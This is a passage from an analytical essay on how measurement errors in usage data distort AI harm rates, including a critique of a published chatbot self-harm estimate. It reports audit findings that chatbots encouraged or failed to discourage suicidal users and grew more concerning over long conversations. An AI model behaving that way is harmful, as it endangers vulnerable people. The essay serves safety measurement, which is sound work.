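With no error, the bias was −2 percent. The small errors had a standard deviation of about 32 percent of a year's exposure, and the large ones more than 100 percent.

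An error shared between workers affects a whole group in one year, for example when a faulty instrument measured the air in their part of the mine. An error shared within a worker affects the same person every year. The real mines may have had this second kind of error, because some miners escaped the strong airstream by spending their breaks in forbidden areas with little ventilation. Their true exposure would have been above their group's figure every year.

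Small errors shared within a worker distorted the results more than twice as much as those shared between workers, because the model depends on a miner's total exposure. The miners worked for 17 years on average. If exposure were equal each year, independent yearly errors of 32 percent would leave an error of about 8 percent in the total, while a constant error of 32 percent would leave the total off by the full 32 percent.

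The same arithmetic applies to AI products. In the running example, true usage has a standard deviation of 50 million, and a classical error with a standard deviation of 25 million reduces the slope from 10 harmful events per million users to 8. If the error were independent each month and the analyst averaged 12 months of usage figures, the slope would be about 9.8. If each company's figure were off by the same amount every month, the slope would still be 8 after averaging. Companies usually keep the same counting method for months or years, so the second case seems more realistic.

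The mild result for errors shared between workers does not show that a company-wide figure is safe to rely on, because Hoffmann and colleagues drew those errors afresh every year, so they partly averaged out over a career. When a group of workers shared the same error in all years, small errors caused a bias of 27 to 29 percent. Hoffmann and colleagues also suspect that an error shared by everyone in a study could distort the results more than one shared by a subgroup.

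### Why Berkson error biased the miners' results

Unshared Berkson error lowered the miners' coefficient by up to 38 percent in a simulation that used a Cox model, in which the death rate is proportional to $e^{\beta X}$. The usual result that Berkson error leaves a slope unchanged applies to straight lines. When Hoffmann and colleagues instead let the death rate rise in a straight line with exposure, the same large errors lowered the coefficient by only 7 percent for Berkson error and 13 percent for classical error.

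But a curved relationship does not by itself explain why the estimate was too low. In a group of miners with a recorded exposure of 100 units, suppose half really had 50 and half had 150. Their death rates would be $e^1 = 2.7$ and $e^3 = 20.1$ times that of unexposed miners, which average 11.4 times. The rate for a miner who really had 100 units would be only 7.4 times as high, so the group's death rate would at first be higher than its recorded exposure implies.

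The miners with 150 units also die about seven times as fast as those with 50. After some years, most of the survivors are miners with 50 units, and the group's relative death rate falls towards 2.7. Stram and colleagues describe this process, in which people with the highest true exposure leave a study sooner than others with the same recorded exposure. It probably explains most of the downward bias, and it would also explain why large Berkson errors shared within a worker lowered the coefficient by 20 percent even in the straight-line model.

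Stram and colleagues expect this effect to matter only when the exposure harms a large share of the people studied. A chatbot that harms 40 of every million users a year loses almost no users that way, and a harm rate model with an offset already assumes that harms rise linearly with usage. The 38 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to the error in an AI harm rate. The result about errors that persist over time is more relevant because it follows from simple addition.

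### When a constant error cancels

As noted earlier, a constant coverage ratio $R$ biases the level of a harm rate but not its trend. The change between two periods is

$$\frac{\text{apparent rate}_2}{\text{apparent rate}_1} = \frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_1} \times \frac{R_2}{R_1}.$$

If $R$ is the same in both periods, it cancels, so the analyst doesn't need to know its value. The shared factor in the 50-country example also cancels when the analyst compares two countries. This is a good reason to trust trends more than levels, and it lends credibility to claims such as the 2026 estimate by Mengesha and colleagues that self-harm per chatbot conversation has fallen.

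The ratio has to be very stable, though. If the usage figures for both periods have a relative error of $\sigma$ and the two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the uncertainty in the change is about $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. With errors of 20 percent, this uncertainty is zero if the correlation is 1, 9 percent if it is 0.9, and 20 percent if it is 0.5. So even with a correlation of 0.9, an analyst can't distinguish a 10 percent improvement in safety from a change in counting.

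Better measurement can also create a false trend. Stayner, Vrijheid and colleagues (2007), in *A Monte Carlo Maximum Likelihood Method for Estimating Uncertainty*, studied 5,345 workers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an American nuclear research centre, whose badges recorded their radiation dose. By the best estimates, the badges overstated the true dose by a factor of 2.05 in 1943, 1.35 from 1944 to 1952, 1.20 from 1953 to 1979 and 1.14 from 1980. If the same true dose had been equally harmful throughout, the harm per unit of recorded dose would have risen by 80 percent between the first period and the last, since $2.05/1.14 \approx 1.8$. An AI company that gets better at removing duplicate accounts would likewise see its reported harm rate rise, even if the true rate stayed the same.

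Stayner and colleagues divided each recorded dose by the factor for its period. The factors were uncertain, and everyone at the laboratory shared them, so the researchers repeated the analysis with 10,000 random sets of factors. The 90 percent interval for the extra cancer risk per unit of dose widened only slightly, from 0.54–12.58 to 0.41–13.31. They suggest that the errors of different periods partly offset one another because no single period dominated the workers' total dose. The study also had only 225 cancer deaths, so the interval was already wide. A chatbot's harm rate based on 10,000 reports and one usage figure would have a much narrower interval before accounting for error in the usage figure, and there would be no errors from other periods to offset that error.

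ChatGPT's usage data also have breaks that could create false trends. Chatterji and colleagues report that their dataset includes messages from logged-out users only from March 2025, almost a year after logged-out use began. They removed these messages from the sample they used to study conversation content, which kept that sample consistent. An analyst who left them in would see usage jump in March 2025 and the harm rate fall.

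The sampling method changed as well. Chatterji and colleagues picked conversations at random and then one message from each, whereas OpenAI samples messages directly for the dataset described on its *data download* page. OpenAI notes that this changes some of the reported shares. Suppose 10 of 1,000 conversations are about suicide and have 40 messages each, while the other 990 have 8 messages each. The share of sampled messages that come from conversations about suicide would be 1 percent under the old method and 4.8 percent under the new one. Joining the two series would make such use appear to have grown almost fivefold.

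### Errors related to the harm

An error in reported usage is differential if it is related to the harm even after accounting for true exposure. *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses* lists nondifferential error as a condition for Berkson error to cause no bias. The error must also be uncorrelated with the other variables in the model. For example, if true usage is 10 percent above the reported figures for companion chatbots and 10 percent below them for coding assistants, the errors can average zero overall. But if both types are equally dangerous, companion chatbots will look 22 percent more harmful per user than coding assistants ($1.1/0.9 \approx 1.22$).

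Differential error often arises when people report their exposure after the harm has occurred. VanderWeele and Li (2018), in *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error*, discuss a study of 2,279 mothers in Peru. Women who reported low social support during pregnancy had 1.51 times the odds of depression. However, the researchers asked about support and depression at the same time. Depression may have led women to judge the same support more harshly, which could account for the whole association.

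A survey on chatbots and mental health could have the same flaw if people in distress blame the chatbot and remember using it more than they did. Unlike simple classical error, this differential error can create a link between use and harm where none exists. VanderWeele and Li show that, under certain assumptions about misreporting, the true odds ratio is at least the observed one divided by the strength of the differential error. If heavy users seem to have twice the odds of harm, and harm raises the odds of reporting heavy use by a factor of 1.5, the true odds ratio is at least 1.33. For misreporting to explain the whole association, harm would have to double the odds of reporting heavy use.

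Stram and colleagues warn that standard corrections for measurement error tend to fail when the error is differential, because those corrections assume nondifferential error.

### The people missing from OpenAI's sample

Company records don't depend on anyone's memory, but they can have differential error if a company removes some users from the data for reasons connected to harm. Chatterji and colleagues report two kinds of figures. Their totals, such as 2,627 million messages a day in June 2025, are exact counts for the consumer plans. Their figures on what people talk about come from software that classified a random sample of about 1.1 million conversations. That sample excludes:

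- users who opted out of letting OpenAI train models on their messages
- users who gave their age as under 18
- conversations that users had deleted
- users whose accounts had been deactivated or banned
- logged-out users

These exclusions apply to the classified sample and not to the total message counts. There are good reasons for most of them, such as privacy, and they may matter little for a study of how people use ChatGPT at work, but they matter more for a study of harm. A company may ban people because they tried to do something dangerous. Someone may delete a conversation about suicide so that their family won't find it. Much of the concern about chatbots is about teenagers, and the sample leaves out those who gave their real age but keeps those who claimed to be adults.

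Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and causes 1,000 harmful events a week, a rate of 10 per million. The sample leaves out 1 percent of the users, who account for 20 percent of the harm. The analyst then sees the equivalent of 800 events among 99 million users, which is 8.1 per million. The measured rate is 19 percent too low, even though the sample includes 99 percent of users. In general, if the sample leaves out a share $u$ of use and a share $h$ of harm,

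$$\frac{\text{measured rate}}{\text{true rate}} = \frac{1-h}{1-u}.$$

| Share of use left out | Share of harm left out | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | Correct |
| 1% | 20% | 19% too low |
| 10% | 20% | 11% too low |
| 10% | 2% | 9% too high |

The case in the last row could occur if many of the banned accounts belonged to spammers, who send many messages but may rarely come to harm themselves. The direction of the bias is therefore uncertain, although the self-harm rate seems more likely to be too low than too high.

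Even if the analyst knows the exact number of users, multiplying it by the rate from the sample still gives an estimate of harmful events that is 19 percent too low. A bigger sample doesn't help either, because it reduces only random error, which can already be small. Chatterji and colleagues found that 1.9 percent of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. In a sample of 1.1 million, that is about 21,000 messages, so the random error in this share is less than 1 percent of its value, while the error from leaving people out could be many times larger.

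The error also depends on where the harm count comes from. If the 1,000 events came from hospitals or news reports, they would include harm involving the missing users, and dividing them by 99 million would make the rate only 1 percent too high. The large error arises when the exclusions also remove harmful events from the numerator.

Differential error cancels in a trend only if the exclusions stay the same. Suppose the company starts banning risky users more readily, so the sample now leaves out 2 percent of users and 40 percent of the harm. With no change in the true rate, the measured rate falls from 8.1 to 6.1 per million, a 24 percent drop. If the company had announced the stricter bans as a safety measure, the drop would look like proof that they worked.

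The date a company draws its sample can produce the opposite trend. If it samples a whole year of conversations on one day, users have had up to a year to delete the oldest ones but only a few days to delete the newest. The company has also had more time to ban the people who wrote the older ones. More of the harmful conversations are then missing from the early months, so harm appears to rise over the year even if the true rate is constant.

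## Users, hours and messages as units of exposure

A chatbot's harm rate per user is its harm rate per hour multiplied by the average number of hours per user:

$$\frac{\text{harms}}{\text{users}} = \frac{\text{harms}}{\text{hours}} \times \frac{\text{hours}}{\text{users}}.$$

Suppose harm per hour falls by 20 percent while people start spending twice as long with the chatbot. Harm per user then rises by 60 percent, since $0.8 \times 2 = 1.6$. The company could truthfully say that its chatbot had become safer per hour of use, even though its users were coming to more harm.

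### Messages per ChatGPT user

The same can happen with messages instead of hours. Chatterji and colleagues report that people on ChatGPT's consumer plans sent 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2,627 million in June 2025. The nearest published user counts are 200 million in late August 2024, from Engadget's *ChatGPT has doubled its weekly active users to 200 million*, and the 700 million from the end of July 2025.

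| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages per day, June | 451 million | 2,627 million | × 5.8 |
| Weekly users, nearest count | 200 million | 700 million | × 3.5 |
| Daily messages per weekly user | 2.3 | 3.8 | × 1.7 |

If harm per message had fallen by 30 percent over that year, harm per user would still have risen by about 16 percent, and total harm would have roughly quadrupled. Harm per user would have fallen only if harm per message had dropped by more than 40 percent.

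Both user counts are a month or two too late. Assuming steady percentage growth between the published milestones, ChatGPT had about 170 million weekly users in June 2024 and 635 million in June 2025, so messages per user rose by 56 percent instead of 66. Using a monthly user count in place of a weekly one causes a larger error. Willison (2024) quotes a press report that about 350 million people used OpenAI's services each month as of June 2024. That count is for the right month, but dividing by it gives only 1.3 daily messages per user. An analyst who compared this with the 3.8 for 2025 would conclude that messages per user had almost tripled.

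Harm per message usually better shows whether the chatbot itself has become safer, while harm per user better shows how much danger a typical user is in. But harm per message or per hour can mislead if harmful behaviour keeps people talking. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. The causation could run either way, since people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to turn it romantic. But if flirtation prolongs conversations, an update that made a chatbot more flirtatious could double both the hours and the harm. Harm per hour would then stay the same, and only harm per user would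 show the increase.

The amount of exposure per user changes over time. OpenAI found that people sent 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up than when they started. At the same harm rate per message, a chatbot whose users all joined six months ago would have a 50 percent higher harm rate per user than one whose users are all new. Harm per user may therefore rise just because a chatbot has stopped attracting new people.

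Messages to AI agents also vary widely in how many actions they trigger. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code. Each prompt led to around 10 actions on average, such as reading a file or editing code, and sometimes to more than 100. Novices' prompts typically led to about 5 actions and experts' prompts to about 12. If every action carried the same small risk of deleting the wrong file, experts would have about 2.4 times the novices' harm rate per prompt but the same rate per action.

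### Giving every user the average

In July 2025, ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. An analyst who doesn't know how many messages each person sent might enter 26 for everybody. Some people sent one message and others sent hundreds, but the true numbers have to average 26 because the analyst divided total messages by total users. This is the closest AI usage data come to true Berkson error, though the user count could still be wrong. If 10 percent of the 700 million were duplicates, the true average was about 29 messages per person.

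Better measurement can't remove the scatter of individual usage around the average. Even if OpenAI published an exact usage total, some people would still use ChatGPT far more than others. Wu and colleagues call real differences between people variability and distinguish them from uncertainty, which is a lack of knowledge.

The average is also right only for the whole group it came from. Chatterji and colleagues found that people under 26 sent nearly half of all messages from adults. Suppose they sent exactly half and made up a third of adult users, and that adults averaged 26 messages a week. Each younger user then sent an average of 39 messages a week and each older user 19.5. An analyst who entered 26 for everyone would find twice as much harm per message among younger users as among older ones, even if every message carried the same risk of harm.

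Separate averages for each group would fix this, but outsiders often can't get them. For example, the map on OpenAI's Signals page ranks countries by messages per person without showing the numbers.

### When the average is enough

Let $X$ be a person's weekly hours with a chatbot and $h(X)$ the harm we expect from that much use. The expected harm per person is the average of $h(X)$ over all users. An analyst who knows only the average hours, $\bar{x}$, would calculate $h(\bar{x})$ instead.

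If harm is proportional to hours, so that $h(X) = \lambda X$, the two are equal:

$$E[\lambda X] = \lambda \bar{x}.$$

A million hours of use cause the same expected harm whether a thousand people or a million people spend them, however unequally the hours are divided.

Now suppose harm rises with the square of hours, $h(X) = cX^2$. The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, so

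$$E[cX^2] = c\,(\bar{x}^2 + \sigma_X^2),$$

where $\sigma_X$ is the standard deviation of hours between people. With a mean of 2 hours and a standard deviation of 3, the true harm is $c(4 + 9) = 13c$, and the analyst predicts $4c$. The true harm is 3.25 times the prediction. The earlier example of harm that grew with squared usage had an error of only 6 percent, because the spread there was a quarter of the mean. Here it is one and a half times the mean.

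By Jensen's inequality, concentrating a given total of hours among fewer people increases the total harm if each extra hour is more dangerous than the one before, and reduces it if each extra hour is less dangerous. For example, if each person's harm is the square of their hours, two people with 2 hours each contribute $4 + 4 = 8$ units of harm, while one person with 4 hours and one with none contribute 16.

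How much this matters depends on how steeply harm rises. The following figures assume that hours are log-normal, with the same mean of 2 and standard deviation of 3.

| Harm per person rises with | True harm divided by harm predicted from the mean |
|---|---|
| the square root of hours | 0.86 |
| hours | 1.00 |
| hours to the power 1.5 | 1.56 |
| the square of hours | 3.25 |
| the cube of hours | 34 |

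The prediction fails completely if harm has a threshold. If only people who spend more than 10 hours a week with a chatbot come to harm, an analyst who assumes everyone spends 2 hours predicts no harm. In the log-normal example, about 2 percent of users spend more than 10 hours, and they account for about 17 percent of all hours.

When harm isn't proportional to use, the rate per hour can also change even if the chatbot doesn't. Under the square rule, if the standard deviation rose from 3 to 4 hours while the mean stayed at 2, harm per hour would rise by 54 percent. If the company discouraged very heavy use and the standard deviation fell from 3 to 2 hours with the same mean, harm per hour would fall by 38 percent. Two products with the same mean and standard deviation can still be compared fairly, since the factor of 3.25 applies to both.

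### How unequal use is

A standard deviation of one and a half times the mean is realistic. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 analysis of the full chat histories of 36 American undergraduates, reports an average of 45 sessions per student and a standard deviation of 66. If harm rose with the square of the number of sessions, an analyst who assigned every student the average would underestimate it by a factor of about 3.2. Some of the spread may only reflect different start dates, and 36 volunteers from one university are weak evidence about hundreds of millions of people.

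*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on a larger sample, 981 people who used ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day in a four-week trial. Individual averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28. The researchers had asked everyone to use it for at least five minutes a day, which probably made use much more equal than it normally is.

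The kind of use that could lead to emotional harm seems to be even more concentrated. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automatic classifiers on the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode to detect signs such as seeking emotional support or treating the chatbot as a friend. For most of these signs, most users showed the sign in few or none of their conversations (for instance, less than 1 percent), while a small number showed it in more than half. So even among heavy users, total messages are a poor measure of exposure to this kind of harm.

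The people in Moore and colleagues' study are an extreme case, with 391,562 messages in their logs, or about 20,600 per person. If half of those came from the user, someone sending 26 messages a week, the average for ChatGPT users, would need almost eight years to send as many.

### Does harm rise faster than use?

Those 19 logs can't be used to test whether harm rises faster than use, because Moore and colleagues recruited people who had reported harm. The sample therefore lacks equally heavy users who were not harmed.

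Fang and colleagues' trial included people with good and bad outcomes. Those who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, socialised less, depended on it more emotionally and showed more problematic use, even after adjustment for their starting levels. But the researchers randomised the type of chatbot and conversation and let participants exceed the daily minimum, so people who were becoming lonelier may have chosen to use it more. The researchers also fitted straight lines, which can't show whether harm rises faster at higher levels of use.

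Phang and colleagues sorted the same participants into tenths by total time and found significantly lower socialisation and more dependence in the highest tenths. This pattern could come from harm that accelerates with use or from harm that rises in a straight line, because each tenth contains the same number of people but can cover a different range of hours. If average use rose gradually from 3 to 7 minutes a day across the first nine tenths and then jumped to 15 in the last, a straight-line effect would also produce a jump in harm in the last tenth.

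If a psychological score rises linearly with use, serious harm could still accelerate if it begins above some threshold score. Suppose scores are normally distributed and the threshold is two standard deviations above the average, so that about 2.3 percent of people are over it. If heavier use raises everyone's score by half a standard deviation, 6.7 percent are over it, and if by a full standard deviation, 15.9 percent are. The second half of that increase adds about twice as many cases as the first.

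Tests of chatbots in long conversations give more direct evidence that risk per message is not constant. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play users who varied across five psychological vulnerabilities, such as psychosis or depression, and six aims, such as getting help with a risky plan. They ran 810 conversations of up to 10 turns with nine chatbots, and a second model rated each reply. Concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on, most steeply for simulated users with mania or psychosis.

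If the risk of each turn rose in proportion to its position, a conversation of $n$ turns would carry a total risk of

$$c\,(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = \frac{c\,n(n+1)}{2},$$

which is close to the square rule. One conversation of 100 turns would then be about nine times as dangerous as ten conversations of 10 turns each, although the number of messages is the same. An analyst would need to know how long conversations are as well as how many messages people send. The two can differ greatly: in Moore and colleagues' logs the median conversation had 14 messages and the mean was 82.

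Several features of the simulations make it risky to infer this rule from them. Weilnhammer and colleagues instructed the simulated users to provoke failures, so a later turn also means that a persistent adversary has had more attempts. Risk stayed low throughout some conversations, and in others it rose and then fell. Results also varied by chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 on a scale where 1 means no concerning behaviour, so its score can hardly have risen during conversations, while Grok 4 scored worst. Newer models generally scored better, and all nine models tested are now old.

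More recent tests suggest that the problem persists. *DelusionEval* (2026) used 589 real conversation histories from 18 people who had reported delusional spirals, and found that current chatbots still behaved in ways associated with such spirals. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) covers 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots. When the teenager pushed back on an answer, failures involving diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points, unless the chatbot had instructions about teenage users. These tests measure what chatbots do, so they can't show how often people come to harm.

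Some of the apparent acceleration arises because Phang and colleagues flagged a conversation if the classifier flagged any message in it. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of messages, it flags about 10 percent of harmless 10-message conversations and 63 percent of harmless 100-message ones. They therefore also calculated the chance that a fixed-size random sample of a conversation's messages would contain a flagged one. With this adjustment, the heaviest users scored relatively lower, but the overall pattern across tenths remained.

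I would therefore be cautious about any particular curve.

### How researchers estimate hours

Hours are harder to count than messages, and researchers estimate them in several ways that produce different errors.

The main US figures on workplace AI use come from Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*. They ask workers whether they used AI on one workday last week, more than one, or every workday, and whether they used it on those days for under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or longer. They then calculate the lowest and highest number of hours consistent with the answers, and report the midpoint.

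Using the midpoint of a range as a person's hours resembles rounding. The error would be Berkson if true hours averaged the midpoint, but they may not. For example, people with a five-day week who used AI on more than one day but not all, for 1 to 4 hours a day, used it for between $2 \times 1 = 2$ and $4 \times 4 = 16$ hours, with a midpoint of 9. If their days and hours are spread evenly and independently over the possible values, they average 3 days of 2.5 hours, or 7.5 hours. The midpoint is then 20 percent too high, which makes the harm rate per hour about 17 percent too low.

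Sampling adds classical error, which is large for small groups. Among workers in scientific occupations, the estimated share of work hours assisted by AI fell from 3.1 percent in late 2024 to 1.3 percent in early 2025, then rose to 3.9 percent the next quarter. Scientists' actual use is very unlikely to have changed that much. If the number of harms had stayed constant, the estimated harm rate per hour of AI use would have more than doubled and then fallen by about two thirds.

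According to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, the national share of workers using generative AI in a given week rose from 28.2 to 39.2 percent between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, while the share of work hours assisted by it rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent. AI-assisted work hours per user therefore grew by about 11 percent, so harm per user and harm per hour would have diverged much less at work than in ChatGPT's consumer data.

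Errors in recall can also run mostly in one direction. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) compares the time TikTok users said they spent on the app with their logs. About 60 percent were roughly right, and almost all the others overestimated their time. Such errors are neither classical nor Berkson, because they don't average zero. If 40 percent of chatbot users reported twice their true hours and the rest were accurate, a harm rate per reported hour would be 29 percent too low, assuming both groups used the chatbot equally.

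People may be even worse at recalling what they use chatbots for. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), only 12 of 52 people who donated their chat histories correctly named their most frequent type of use, and they tended to underestimate how often they asked subjective personal questions. So a survey could overstate total hours while understating the hours most relevant to emotional harm.

Company logs avoid recall errors, but they don't record how long someone spent reading and typing. Phang and colleagues estimated this by counting the time until the next message if it was under a minute, and 15 seconds otherwise. They compared this method with the known length of voice conversations and found that its estimates tended to be too low. Such an estimate has an individual error for each person, much like classical error, plus a downward bias that makes harm per hour too high.

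Product changes can also change the bias. Suppose a new model takes longer to answer, and the typical gap between messages grows from 50 to 70 seconds as a result. The recorded time per message falls from 50 seconds to 15, even though people are spending longer. If harm per message stays the same, harm per recorded hour more than triples.

Hours pose a different problem for agents, because an agent can keep working while its user does something else. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Assigning each user 20 hours would create Berkson error if that average were exact and covered the same people and use as the harm count. But the company's analysis of sessions leaves out non-interactive use, which it calls a substantial share of activity. If an analyst counted harms from all use but hours only from interactive sessions, the harm rate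 per hour would be too high, even if the company had logged those sessions precisely.

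## A published estimate examined: chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues calculated a harm rate for chatbots and self-harm. Their exposure is the number of conversations in which an American asks a chatbot for support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They count a conversation as a harmful event if the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them, whether or not the user comes to harm.

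They estimate 2.4 million poor responses in 4 million relevant conversations for 2024, and 4 million in 12 million for 2025. Poor responses rose by about two thirds while the harm rate fell from 0.60 to 0.33 per conversation, a pattern they call "Mitigating". All four totals come from ChatGPT's user numbers and a few percentages, because nobody counted the conversations.

### From weekly users to poor responses

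Mengesha and colleagues calculate month by month, starting with ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide. They put these at 140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025, and interpolate linearly between these dates. They assume that 18 percent of these users are American. To include other chatbots, they divide by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to generative AI platforms, which fell from about 75 to about 60 percent.

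They then apply OpenAI's figure that around 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Finally, they multiply by the share of poor responses, which they infer from OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT's default models. This share is 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October.

| Step | January 2024 | December 2025 |
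|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users | 140 million | 850 million |
| American users (18%) | 25 million | 153 million |
| American users of all chatbots (divided by 75% and 63%) | 34 million | 243 million |
| Users with a relevant conversation each week (0.15%) | 51,000 | 365,000 |
| Relevant conversations in the month (4.33 weeks) | 220,000 | 1.6 million |
| Poor responses (60% and 8%) | 130,000 | 126,000 |

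The last row is surprising, given that total harm supposedly rose. On these inputs, poor responses climb to more than 600,000 in July 2025, drop to about 230,000 in August, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model, and end the year slightly below their January 2024 level. The annual total for 2025 is higher only because of the first seven months. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a spike and reversal within a period.

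### The kind of error in each input

The 0.15 percent comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI calls it an initial estimate that may change materially, and explains that detecting something so rare means tolerating some false alarms. If 0.10 percent of users had such conversations and the detector caught them all, but wrongly flagged another 0.05 percent, a third of the reported 0.15 percent would be false alarms.

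The figure is also too narrow for the question, because someone can seek support for self-harm without any explicit sign of suicidal planning. It counts weekly users rather than conversations, so a person with five relevant conversations in a week counts once, and a single conversation that runs into a second week counts twice. Mengesha and colleagues also apply one worldwide estimate from 2025 to Americans in both years. They had few better options, because OpenAI has published little else on prevalence. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, gives a new total of more than 900 million weekly users but no new figure for suicidal planning, and its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), from May, doesn't give one either.

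The standard case of Berkson error is assigning a group's average to each of its members. The 0.15 percent assigned to every chatbot is not a group average because it comes from ChatGPT alone, so the other chatbots' percentages need not be centered on it. Companion apps such as Character.AI are popular with teenagers and people use them for emotional conversations, so their percentage could well be higher.

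Suppose the figure were 0.30 percent on all chatbots other than ChatGPT. The coverage ratio $R$ would be 1.25 in January 2024, when the other chatbots had 25 percent of traffic, and 1.37 in December 2025, when they had 37 percent. The estimate would be too low in both months and would understate the growth in exposure.

The traffic shares come from web measurement, which has some classical sampling error. A more serious problem is that they measure visits rather than people. The estimate of 243 million weekly American users in December 2025 is almost as large as the number of American adults who use the internet at all, which Mengesha and colleagues put at 249 million in their appendix on deepfake scams. This is probably because someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini counts twice. The shares are also uncertain. PolitiFact put ChatGPT's share at about 71 percent in December 2025, which would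 lower the estimate to about 215 million.

The estimate uses a single US share for all 24 months, although OpenAI reports that ChatGPT's user base has become more global. If the US share had fallen from 20 percent in 2024 to 16 percent in 2025, relevant conversations would have grown by a factor of 2.4 instead of 3.

| Input | Main error | Effect on the harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users | Duplicates and old milestones, shared by many months | Almost none |
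| ChatGPT's share of traffic | Classical sampling error, and double counting across chatbots | Almost none |
| US share of users | One value for every month, probably drifting | Almost none |
| Users with signs of suicidal planning | One chatbot's value given to all, so the errors needn't average zero | None if all chatbots respond equally well |
| Share of poor responses | Test scores from unusually hard conversations | All of it |

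### Why the user count nearly cancels

In an ordinary harm rate $Y/W$, someone counts the harms separately, so an error in reported usage $W$ passes straight into the rate. Here Mengesha and colleagues calculate the harms from $W$. Let $W_m$ be the estimated number of relevant conversations in month $m$ and $p_m$ the share with poor responses. The harm rate for a year is then

$$\frac{\sum_m p_m W_m}{\sum_m W_m}.$$

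This rate is an average of the monthly shares of poor responses, weighted by use. If every $W_m$ is double its true value, both sums double and the rate stays the same. In 2024 the share is 0.60 in every month, so the rate is 0.60 whatever the user count.

In 2025 the user count still matters a little, because the share of poor responses changes during the year and the count determines how much weight each month gets. With steady growth, about 44 percent of the year's relevant conversations fall in January to July, 20 percent in August and September, and 36 percent in October to December. The rate is therefore

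$$0.44 \times 0.60 + 0.20 \times 0.20 + 0.36 \times 0.08 = 0.33.$$

If use had been flat all year, the rate would have been 0.40. So part of the apparent improvement comes from more people using chatbots after the better models arrived. If use did grow, that part of the improvement is real, because more conversations took place with the better models.

Mengesha and colleagues probably use a growth path that is somewhat too steep. Their 300 million for January 2025 looks like an old milestone, since Chatterji and colleagues report almost 350 million weekly users two months earlier. The straight line that Mengesha and colleagues draw also gives roughly 625 million at the end of July, when Chatterji and colleagues counted more than 700 million. Drawing the line through Chatterji and colleagues' two counts gives the earlier months more weight, but raises the rate for 2025 only to about 0.35.

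Mengesha and colleagues write that the harm rate fell by a factor of "3/1.7 = 0.55", but the fraction is inverted. Harm grew by a factor of $4/2.4 = 1.67$ and exposure by a factor of 3, so the rate changed by a factor of $1.67/3 = 0.56$, a fall of 44 percent.

The cancellation doesn't apply to the totals. If the true number of American users was half the estimate in both years, there were 1.2 million poor responses in the first year rather than 2.4 million, and 2 million in the second rather than 4 million. The 4 million figure depends on the user count, the traffic shares, the US share, the 0.15 percent and the share of poor responses.

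### The response tests behind the fall

The fall of 44 percent therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI's tests, which OpenAI didn't design to measure ordinary use. It selected conversations likely to produce bad answers, and warns that the resulting error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes them as closer to a worst case. The conversations are typically very long and contain bad answers from older models. According to the same document, undesired responses in sensitive situations are extremely rare in real use.

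So it is hard to believe that ChatGPT responded poorly in 60 percent of real conversations about suicide in 2024. This would matter less for the trend if the tests exaggerated failure rates by the same factor throughout. If real failure rates were always one-twentieth of the test rates, the harm rate would have been 0.030 in 2024 and 0.017 in 2025, still a fall of 44 percent. The totals would shrink to 120,000 and 200,000.

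But the measured improvement in the models differs between tests. OpenAI compared the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5 on several sets of self-harm conversations, some of them in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

| Test | Poor responses, August version | Poor responses, October version | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 challenging conversations, October statement | 23% | 9% | 61% |
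| Self-harm intent, October addendum | 12.6% | 6.7% | 47% |
| Self-harm instructions, October addendum | 19.5% | 11.0% | 44% |
| Self-harm intent, November addendum | 10.7% | 10.7% | None |
| Self-harm instructions, November addendum | 14.2% | 5.7% | 60% |
| Shares used by Mengesha and colleagues | 20% | 8% | 60% |

Data from real traffic give some support for the larger falls. OpenAI estimated that the rate of responses falling short of its standards on suicide and self-harm dropped by 65 percent as it rolled out the October model and other safeguards. Another step matters more to the harm rate. If the October version had been no better than the August one, the rate for 2025 would still have fallen by 37 percent, to about 0.38 instead of 0.33.

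Most of the fall depends on the earlier step, from GPT-4o's 60 percent to GPT-5's 20 percent, for which there is much less evidence. OpenAI's October statement doesn't give an overall failure rate for GPT-4o on suicide and self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues note that they had to work from graphs and relative changes, and that they found no data for the models before GPT-4o, though ChatGPT still used them in early 2024.

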